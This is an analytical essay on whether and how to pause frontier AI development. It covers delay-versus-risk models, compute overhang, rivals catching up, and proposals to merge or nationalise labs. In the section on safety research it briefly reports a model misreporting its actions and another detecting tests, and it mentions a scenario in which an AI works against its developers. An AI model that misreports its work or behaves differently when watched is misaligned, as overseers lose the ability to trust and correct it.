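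The economic cost is just as uncertain. If more capable AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 4%, delaying it by a year would leave the economy about 2% smaller in every later year. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, say that slowing AI "should not be taken lightly" because of what AI could do for medicine and robotic labour. They still want the government to prepare now for a slowdown, in case automated AI research turns out to be as dangerous as many researchers expect.

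A long delay to superintelligence might still leave room for extraordinary growth. In *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to wait until 2040, the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. The newsletter dismisses these economics as absurd. They are a weak basis for claiming that a pause would cost little, but they show that people can support a long pause and still expect rapid change.

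Delay also leaves the world exposed to other dangers for longer. Bostrom thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and defend against new biological weapons. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But more capable AI could also make weapons easier to design, as Smith fears, so it's unclear whether a pause would increase these risks overall.

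### A break-even model

A simple model can weigh the extra safety against the cost of waiting. Let T be the length of the delay in years, p(T) the chance of catastrophe when development goes ahead after that delay, and δ the share of AI's benefits lost with each year of waiting. The best delay maximises

e^(−δT) × (1 − p(T)).

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% now and a year of safety work would cut it to 8%. If a good outcome now is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, going ahead at once is worth 0.90. If the value of a good outcome falls by 1% a year, waiting a year is worth e^(−0.01) × 0.92, or about 0.91, so waiting is better. At 3% a year, waiting is worth about 0.89, so going ahead is better. The two options are equal at about 2.2% a year.

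If each year of work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the first year removes 2 percentage points, the second 1.6 and the third less than 1.3. At some point another year is no longer worth its cost. Let r be the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks, which is about 0.22 here. The best time to stop waiting is when

p = δ/(δ + r).

With δ at 1%, this gives a risk of 4.3%, which developers would reach after nearly four years. With δ at 3%, it gives about 12%. The starting risk is already below 12%, so developers shouldn't wait at all.

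*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier essay about the same choice, also found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. Its author called it worrying that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

The answer depends heavily on how fast safety research progresses. If a year's work cut the risk from 10% to only 9.5%, waiting would be worthwhile only if each year of delay caused a loss of less than about 0.6%. The model also assumes that waiting never makes AI more dangerous, which might be wrong if a pause creates an overhang or moves the work to less careful developers.

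### Bostrom's calculations

Bostrom works through a more detailed model that counts only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with heart disease. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease.

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average, since they could still die from accidents or other causes. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for x up to about 97%.

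This startling figure comes from the enormous prize and the lack of any option to wait. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Once Bostrom lets developers delay, he usually finds a better choice than launching into a very high risk. These are some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that give people the longest expected lives:

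| Yearly reduction in remaining risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In most cases, the longest waits come when safety improves at a moderate rate, because delay achieves little if progress is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. The results otherwise depend heavily on people's preferences. With a 50% starting risk and a 1% yearly reduction, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

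Bostrom's death rate also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. His model assumes a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives people an average of 40 remaining years. But only about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year, because most people are not close to the end of their lives. Using 0.75% in the case with a 20% starting risk and a 10% yearly reduction lengthens the best delay from eight months to roughly ten years. The actual best delay would be somewhat shorter because today's population would age during the wait, but it would still be years longer than Bostrom's.

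He also considers what developers should do if they don't know the risk but can test for it. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, and one with a 10% chance fails 10% of the time, so a single test does little to distinguish them. These weak tests still help a little, because developers can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. This supports a pause that depends on evidence over one with a fixed end date, provided developers would keep waiting after a bad result.

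### Whose lives count

Delay looks very harmful if only people now alive count, since many of them will die during a long wait. If future generations count too, extinction becomes much worse because it would prevent all of their lives, while a few years' delay would lose only a tiny part of a potentially very long future. The break-even model would then use a much smaller δ. If δ were 0.1% a year and safety work still removed a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay would be about 14 years, and the risk would fall from 10% to less than 0.5%.

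Bostrom says at the start that he has left out the effect on future people, and he cites his own 2003 work, which showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His arguments for speed are therefore much more persuasive to someone who cares mainly about people alive today than to someone who gives great weight to humanity's long-term survival.

People alive today also have different interests. The old and the seriously ill have less time to wait, and people whose lives are very hard have less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch. A healthy young person could reasonably want to wait longer, and so could an older person who cares more about a grandchild's safety than about living longer.

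Critics worry about how others will use Bostrom's paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a complicated moral question and would not defend that part as the whole answer.

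In another exchange about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he defended the focus on existing people by comparing it with ordinary politics. Voters and governments, he wrote, give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and relatively little even to people now living in other countries. This is a fair description of how governments usually behave, but it is a weak reason to ignore future generations when deciding how long to wait, because extinction, unlike most government mistakes, would leave no one alive to correct it.

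## How a pause could fail or backfire

The break-even model counts only the benefits people lose by waiting. Critics think a pause could also make AI itself more dangerous. AI researcher Nora Belrose gave one of the fullest versions of this case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), during an online debate about a moratorium. Belrose predicted that a pause would weaken alignment research, make later progress more sudden, and drive development underground or abroad.

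### Overhang

Chips and training methods can keep improving while large training runs are banned. Any improvement builds up as unused capacity, called an overhang, which developers can use all at once when the ban ends.

After a one-year pause, the next frontier training run could be up to 15 times as large as the last one before it, measured in effective compute, which is the compute a run would have needed with the previous year's methods. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an older Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes methods nearly 3 times as efficient each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3. Multiplying the two rates gives 5 × 3 = 15. If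 the agreement also froze the chips available for training, only the methods would improve, and the next run would be about 3 times as large.

| What happens to compute during a one-year stop | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Step at the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows the trend | 5× | 3× | 15× |
| It follows the trend, but training runs get no longer | 3.2× | 3× | About 10× |
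| Spending on chips stays level while chips get cheaper | 1.5× | 3× | About 4.5× |
| The chips available for training are frozen | 1× | 3× | 3× |

The second row uses a figure from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which separates growth in computing power from the trend towards longer training runs. Which row applies depends on how the pause affects investment. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so many of the sites due to open during a one-year pause would already be under construction when it began. If companies could keep selling their existing models, they would also have the money and a reason to keep building, so such a pause would tend to leave a larger overhang.

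The efficiency figure is much less certain than the compute figure. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for compute. For efficiency, Anson Ho reviewed published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found that they ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A rate of 10 would raise the step from 15 to 50, or from 3 to 10 with frozen chips. Across his interval, the step with frozen chips would range from 2 to 50.

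A freeze on chips might also slow improvements in methods, because some improvements matter more in larger runs. In one set of experiments that Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that extra researchers, human or AI, may need more compute for their experiments. If so, a limit on chips would reduce the overhang more than the table indicates.

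A 15-fold increase in effective compute from one model to the next need not put AI ahead of where it would have been without a pause. Suppose a developer normally trains a new model every four months, each with about 2.5 times the effective compute of the one before. In a year without a pause, it would train three models and increase effective compute about 15-fold (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5). After a year's pause, it could make the same increase with one model. That model would be no more capable than the third would have been, and probably somewhat less, since no intermediate models would have helped with the research. The harm is that people would encounter the new abilities all at once, without two weaker models in which to find the problems.

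Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit in stages. If they multiplied it by 2.5 every two months, provided each new model passed its tests, developers would be back on the old trend in about a year. Belrose doubted that such a schedule would solve the problem, because progress during the restart would still be faster than normal. In this example, models would arrive twice as often as before the pause. Governments could avoid this by allowing one step every four months and accepting a permanent delay of a year, but developers would then have spare chips and a constant reason to lobby for faster steps.

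A fast restart after a pause can be safer, according to a model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having an AI system in use, which builds up over time, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. In Gan's scenario, AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower that chance by nearly 5 percentage points, because the developer would wait with a fairly harmless system and then, with more compute, pass quickly through the dangerous levels. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk, because the developer would be waiting with a dangerous system.

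These numbers are illustrative, and the result assumes that the danger of a step depends on its size and not its speed. If the monthly danger instead rose with the square of the speed, crossing the same range twice as fast would take half as long but carry four times the danger each month, so the total danger would double. People who fear an overhang believe something like this, because a faster advance leaves less time to notice and correct a failure.

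The company pauses of 2026 were too short to settle the matter. If the trend is 15-fold growth a year, a two-week pause creates a step of about 11%, and a six-week delay creates one of about 37%. Both are smaller than the usual step between successive models in the example above.

### Followers catch up

If only the leading developers pause, the others keep closing the gap. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. An American pause would slow Chinese companies too, because they learn from American methods and from the answers of American models.

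Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with an equation. The follower's speed is the sum of its own research and a term for copying, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. At his figure of 10.6%, copying alone would halve the gap every six and a half months but never fully close it, so the follower has to close the rest through its own research. In his main example, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to reach a halted leader. Gan chose the copying rate to reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimate, so this result doesn't confirm that estimate.

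Smaller developers may catch up faster than the usual efficiency figures imply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. At the usual figure of 3-fold, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about four years to match today's frontier. At 16-fold it would need 20 months, and at 60-fold less than 14. Such estimates rest on few models, so the upper figure deserves caution, but even a 16-fold annual fall would let many more developers reach the frontier during a two-year pause.

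A pause could make the next race more dangerous by letting more developers catch up with the leader. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford philosopher warns that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts. In the 2013 racing model, the level of safety a leader can maintain is proportional to its lead, so a pause that halved the lead would also halve the safety.

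The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. This requires good intelligence about Chinese progress and a government willing to end the pause quickly. The group also argues that a slowdown could lengthen the American lead if companies used it to protect their model weights. It thinks that, at present, China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built one. A leading country with weak security therefore gives up less by pausing than its apparent lead suggests.

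### Work moves elsewhere

Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely, and others to set up illegal projects and train their models on computers abroad. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, adds that the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey. A badly enforced pause would therefore let the companies that care least take the lead in frontier development.

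However, people can move much faster than data centres. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and a country that began building a rival on the first day of a one-year pause would probably not finish before the pause ended, so it would have to rely on the chips it already had. A pause of several years would give it time to build, unless the countries that make advanced chips refused to supply them.

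Researchers also have less reason to leave if their employer can offer them other work. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees towards safety and security work for its November delay, so a company can stop one project without dismissing the people who worked on it. But that delay was short and sales continued, so it is weak evidence of what staff would do if the law banned their main work for years.

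Open-weight models are a more immediate problem. They trail closed models by about four months, so if their developers stayed outside the pause, users might soon be able to download models as capable as the paused ones and remove the safeguards. A pause meant to prevent misuse would need to restrict both training and the publication of weights.

A government could also shift the work into its military by exempting the armed forces from the pause. Researchers might then continue in secret, with fewer outside testers and more interest in weapons. The obvious remedy is to remove the exemption, but a government that fears a secret foreign project will be reluctant to do so.

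### Research the rule does not cover

Scher and colleagues note that a cap on training compute still lets developers improve their methods. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A cap set at the compute used for GPT-4.5 would have allowed GPT-5.

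*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated what share of past algorithmic improvements had needed less compute than various caps would allow. It concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such research dramatically. Better data may matter even more. Ho thinks it accounts for most of the measured gains in efficiency. During a pause, a company could still collect expert answers or design practice tasks for its models, since neither requires a large training run, and then use them when the pause ended.

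Regulators could regulate how a company divides its compute instead of the size of each training run. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. A company that secretly used its safety compute for capability work would pay for the computing and then have to share the findings with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

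The plan also forbids companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, since otherwise a "customer" could do the forbidden work for them. Even so, the plan would only slow AI development. In Gan's scenario, with minimum shares like these, an advance that would have taken 18 months takes 30. Companies could also avoid using their best code and models in research they had to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to their most advanced systems.

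### Safety research falls behind

Belrose's main objection was that alignment depends on trial and error. Researchers test a method on a model, see how it fails and correct it, and a pause would leave them testing on old models. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when people worried about AI had no general-purpose system to study and worked mostly on theory. She thought much of that theory had turned out to be useless or misleading. She also expected regulators to require approval for safety experiments that might improve capabilities, which would slow the research further.

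Amodei's criticism of the 2023 letter supports part of this objection. But the objection is much weaker now, because researchers could still study the agents behind the 2026 incidents during a pause at today's level. In a summary of an interview, Reed relays another reply, that experiments on frontier models can only test systems that fall short of superintelligence. Some problems may appear only in models more capable than any available for testing, and theory could help with those whether or not training continues.

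Later events have given less support to her optimism about alignment. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. She also argued that developers can inspect and change every number in a model, and that training would almost surely make a secret plan to harm people less likely. Commenters on her essay objected that nobody could reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that has learned to behave well only in training.

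In 2026 GPT-6.1 Astra misreported some of its actions, and GPT-6 Astra could often tell when it was being tested. Neither case proves that a model had a secret plan, but both support the commenters. Developers have access to every weight but do not yet have a dependable way to predict a model's behaviour. However, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation of the break-in, which is the kind of improvement Belrose's trial and error should produce.

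A pause could also reduce funding for safety research if it hurt companies' sales or investment, which pay for much of that research. The pauses of 2026 avoided this by leaving sales alone, and the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would protect both sales and safety research. It is harder to predict how a pause would affect the sense of urgency about safety. A quiet year might persuade politicians that the danger was exaggerated, but the 2026 pauses followed alarming events and prompted companies to put more people on safety.

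### Whether gradual progress is the alternative

Much of Belrose's case depends on her view that progress would be gradual without a pause, so developers could use each model to help align a slightly stronger one. If so, a pause would replace safe, gradual progress with a dangerous jump in capabilities.

That assumption looks weaker now. Epoch AI's index of frontier capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so the pace more than doubled without a pause. The new trend has been steady, but Amodei reports a further acceleration since the summer as AI systems do more of the research. If automated research is about to make progress sudden anyway, refusing to pause will not keep it gradual.

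Belrose's argument about international politics was stronger. She assumed that a real pause would leave out some important countries, because each stood to gain so much from continuing. When a critic called a pause a stop-gap until stronger international rules were in place, she replied that calling it a stop-gap did not mean the rules would follow. A reader of her guest post agreed that the crux was whether other countries would join. Her doubt stands, because neither Washington nor Beijing has so far agreed to limit the speed of development, though there is more dialogue between them now than when she wrote.

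### Partial and universal pauses

The risks that outsiders catch up and that work moves to laxer countries apply mainly to a partial pause. Both risks shrink as more countries join, and they would disappear if every country joined and complied. One advantage of a partial pause is that the overhang can't grow for long. Developers outside the pause keep producing intermediate models that everyone can study, and the leaders will want to resume before those developers overtake them.

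Overhang, research outside the rule, a shortage of new models for safety work, and a crowd of developers waiting at the limit could undermine even a universal pause. Overhang may be worse under a universal pause because the pause can last longer. Two years at the trend rates would allow a 225-fold jump, compared with a 9-fold jump if chips were frozen. Over ten years, Belrose expected better hardware alone to make AI systems at least 16 times faster, and Epoch AI's latest figure for chip performance per dollar implies a gain of more than 50 times. These rates may not last, but they are why a long pause would have to limit chips and research as well as training.

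A stock of unused chips also makes a universal pause harder to maintain. In Gan's example, a secret project would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of a joint pause, but less than six after two years, because compute keeps growing. The other country would therefore have less and less time to detect the project and respond. He calculates that the agreement would remain worth its inspection costs for about 19 months, or 32 if inspections cost half as much. Those figures depend on invented payoffs, but both are shorter than the five-year pause planned in *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project fears a very fast advance if such an agreement collapsed, and it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which would presumably let each side destroy the other's chips.

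Belrose would oppose even a universal pause that worked, because she thinks the power needed to enforce it could lead to a permanent global tyranny. This objection is strongest against a long ban on research, which requires governments to watch people as well as data centres. A short pause on the largest training runs would need much less surveillance and would leave a smaller overhang.

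## Ways of combining developers

Merging developers would leave fewer companies that could break a pause or race when it ended. They could be combined through voluntary mergers, through national or international projects, or under a more limited plan that combines only their pretraining. None of this has begun, but Altman has talked to his staff about merging the leading laboratories.

At a meeting in mid-October 2026, Sam Altman described three ways the race to superintelligence might end. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* summarises the original report by The Information, which relied on people familiar with the meeting. Altman preferred an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under what he called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the main laboratories would merge or do their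 research through one consortium that supplied models to the participating countries. In the last scenario, which Altman called "terrible", a company with self-improving AI would become rich enough to cut its rivals off from chips, or "melt everyone else's GPUs".

Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it waited for others to coordinate, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). OpenAI hopes to decide within a year which of three routes to governing superintelligence to support.

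The "Demis plan" goes well beyond what Hassabis now proposes. In July he suggested a standards body to which companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are working on such a body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. These companies are the most obvious candidates for a merger, but the body is designed on the assumption that they will stay separate. Meta and Nvidia oppose the body because they think it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026).

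OpenAI's public position also favours several developers. In April, The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* noted that Altman wanted to spread AI widely among users but did not present a range of competing providers as the way to do it. OpenAI's statement of 30 November does, supporting "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed" and rejecting a race with a "sole winner". This position is compatible with a merger of two companies, but hard to reconcile with combining all the leaders.

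### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised something close to a voluntary merger. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The company later cited this clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways its structure discouraged a race in the last stages of development.

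It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's new list of principles published on 26 April, leaves it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the new document doesn't explicitly withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in late June. The new document says that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. This is a much weaker promise, because OpenAI could collaborate on a problem and then go back to competing.

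The original clause would have been difficult to apply anyway. OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Each could argue that the other should give way. The Charter binds only OpenAI, and the clause applies only if the other project is going to build AGI first. It makes most sense when one developer is far ahead, but the leading American companies are usually only months apart.

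### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

The best-known attempt to merge two frontier developers came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then approached Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, about replacing him and possibly combining the companies. Amodei declined both proposals, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023). Palazzolo wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, that the merger idea did not get very far.

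Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, later gave lawyers a slightly different account. He said Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was interested at first and then refused. Altman was back in charge within days.

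The episode shows that rivals can seriously consider merging when one loses its leader. But the approach was partly an attempt to find a new chief executive, so it is weak evidence that either company would merge to make AI safer. Both companies were also much smaller then, and neither was publicly traded.

### What a merger would require now

Anthropic and OpenAI would have to merge by exchanging shares, because all the money Anthropic has just raised would buy less than a tenth of OpenAI. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing and an accompanying private share sale raised more than $107 billion, a record, and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion and may list in 2027.

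They would then argue about the price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* put Anthropic's market value after the first day of trading at $1.3 trillion based on existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, for example to employees. If OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, Anthropic's investors would deserve 51% of the combined company at the lower value and 59% at the higher, a difference worth more than $200 billion.

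Both boards would have to approve the deal, and shareholders would normally vote on it. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit and could give safety as a reason to merge. Investors who thought the terms unfair could still sue. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so most of the money at stake belongs to other people.

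Some of those investors have mixed interests. Google owns part of Anthropic but competes with it. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they might gain if a merger raised prices. But they also sell both companies computing power or chips, and a merged developer that slowed down might buy less.

Existing contracts would make slowing down expensive. Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). A month later, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* put OpenAI's cloud commitments at $1.4 trillion. A merged company would inherit these obligations. It could use the capacity to serve customers instead of training models, but only if it found enough customers.

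Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Before merging, the companies would have to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait, normally for 30 days. The agencies can extend the review by demanding more information, and they can ask a court to block the deal. The European Union and the United Kingdom would probably review it too.

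Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, antitrust agencies measure a market's concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this total by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. Suppose five developers have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of a market, which gives a total of 2,250. Merging the two largest would add 2 × 30 × 25, or 1,500 points, and merging the two smallest would add 300, so the agencies would presume that any merger among the five is harmful.

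The companies could try to rebut the presumption, but it would be hard to do so on safety grounds. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that wider social or economic benefits could not justify a merger that substantially lessened competition. If a merger did go through, however, the combined company could slow its own research without needing an agreement between rivals, which antitrust law might forbid.

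A voluntary merger of the leaders is therefore very unlikely while investors value each of them at more than a trillion dollars. A market crash could change that. Courts are more willing to allow a merger when one company is about to fail and no other buyer would do less harm to competition. Investors were already worried about an AI bubble in November, and the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 11% since early October. But a struggling developer would probably sell to whichever rich company made the best offer, and the buyer might want its staff and chips so it could develop AI faster.

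Smaller developers can disappear without a formal merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI startup, and paid to license its models. More deals like this could reduce the number of developers, but they wouldn't end competition among the leading ones.

### A government project

A government could combine developers that don't want to merge. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which used public money and private contractors, under military control, to build the first atomic bombs. The United States started that project largely from scratch, but an AI project would have to take over work that private companies already do or compete with them for chips and researchers.

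The American railways are a closer precedent. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of most of them for the war, and the government ran competing lines as a single system. Congress based compensation on each railway's earlier earnings, and the companies got their lines back in 1920. A similar law could put OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI laboratories of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI under one management for a few years without the government having to buy them.

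The president probably couldn't do this without Congress. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority because Congress hadn't given it to him. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Buying just Anthropic and OpenAI at their recent valuations would cost about $2.75 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year.

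The president can already use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and put them first, and to direct how they allocate goods and services needed for national defence. Early in 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models. Fortune, as relayed by SoylentNews, described this as potentially "a sort of soft nationalization". But these powers are very different from a power to order rival companies to merge.

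*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, shows how a president might stretch the Act. In its slowdown ending, staff at the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, find evidence that their best AI is working against them. The president uses the Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, which gives it a larger lead over China and more time to build a model that people can monitor.

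If training compute grows fivefold a year, multiplying OpenBrain's computing by 2.5 would equal about seven months of normal growth. That lead would be useful but hard to gain so quickly. Many of the chips belong to cloud companies, not the developers that use them, and Google runs its models on chips it designed. Companies losing their chips would also sue, arguing that the Act doesn't allow the president to close a business and have its equipment sold to a competitor. They might well win, unless they had accepted the deal in return for money or a share of OpenBrain.

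Governments could also take ownership of AI companies gradually. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies, but argues that nationalisation has already begun through public investment, control over chips and national security vetoes. He cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. The Trump administration has taken about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives it unusual power over the company.

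Small stakes like these would not combine any developers, and Kalash prefers them to carry no votes. Bernie Sanders, by contrast, proposed that the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in shares to a public fund, which would get seats on their boards and the power to "block decisions", according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). A fund with half the votes in every large developer could tell them all to slow down while they remained separate companies. Panellists on Moonshots, a podcast that usually opposes government interference, called 50% impossible but were open to 5% to 10%, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). The article also mentions a conflict of interest that applies to any stake, since a government that profits from AI sales has less reason to restrict them.

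Opinion on full public control is sharply divided. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central control. Reason adds that people once thought Facebook's dominance would last unless the government intervened, but then teenagers went elsewhere. The Facebook example is a good argument against nationalising a company for being popular, but it doesn't answer someone who wants control because the technology is dangerous.

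Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think this very likely on the current trajectory. He is probably right, because Trump opposes a slowdown and the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress are too small to override his veto. A war with China, or an AI attack that caused mass casualties, could change the politics within weeks. The government would then probably start with temporary control and emergency contracts, since buying the developers would take much longer.

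### A monopoly on pretraining

Another plan would combine only the most expensive stage of development, giving one project the sole right to pretrain frontier models. The project would test the models for catastrophic risks and do only as much further training as those tests and its own AI-assisted research required. At least six private companies would then license the models, adapt them to different uses and compete for customers. The project could not sell AI services to the public.

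The division is technically plausible. OpenAI already plans to build several versions of GPT-6 from the same pretrained model, and smaller companies make products from open-weight models that others trained. Each licensee would also avoid the cost of pretraining its own model. Electricity markets often work similarly, with one company running the local power lines and rivals using them to sell power to homes.

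Companies are unlikely to set this up by themselves. Each would have to give up a stage of work that it considers a strength, and a joint venture of all the leading developers would face the same competition laws as a merger or a pact. Congress could create the monopoly by law instead. It would then have to set the licence fees, decide which companies qualify for a licence, and stop the project from favouring any of them.

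The project would also need strict limits on its activities. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests restricting a central project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. It warns that such limits are set by policy, so a government could remove them more easily than it could recreate competing developers.

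The plan is less useful now that reinforcement learning produces so much of the improvement in frontier models. If licensees could do unlimited reinforcement learning, they would continue to race after pretraining was finished, and could even race harder by spending the money they saved on pretraining. The law would therefore need to limit large reinforcement learning runs too, or make licensees do them on the project's computers, where the project's staff could monitor them. The second option would also keep the weights in one place, rather than at six or more companies where they could be stolen.

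No government has adopted this plan, and it would require nearly as much political will as full nationalisation. It could become more attractive after an emergency takeover, as a way to return most of the business to private companies while the government kept control of new base models.

### An international project

Several governments could develop AGI together. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries founded in 1954 because none of them could easily afford its equipment alone. Some supporters of a "CERN for AI" want a public laboratory that works alongside private companies, while in Altman's "Demis plan" the leading companies would merge into the laboratory or work through it.

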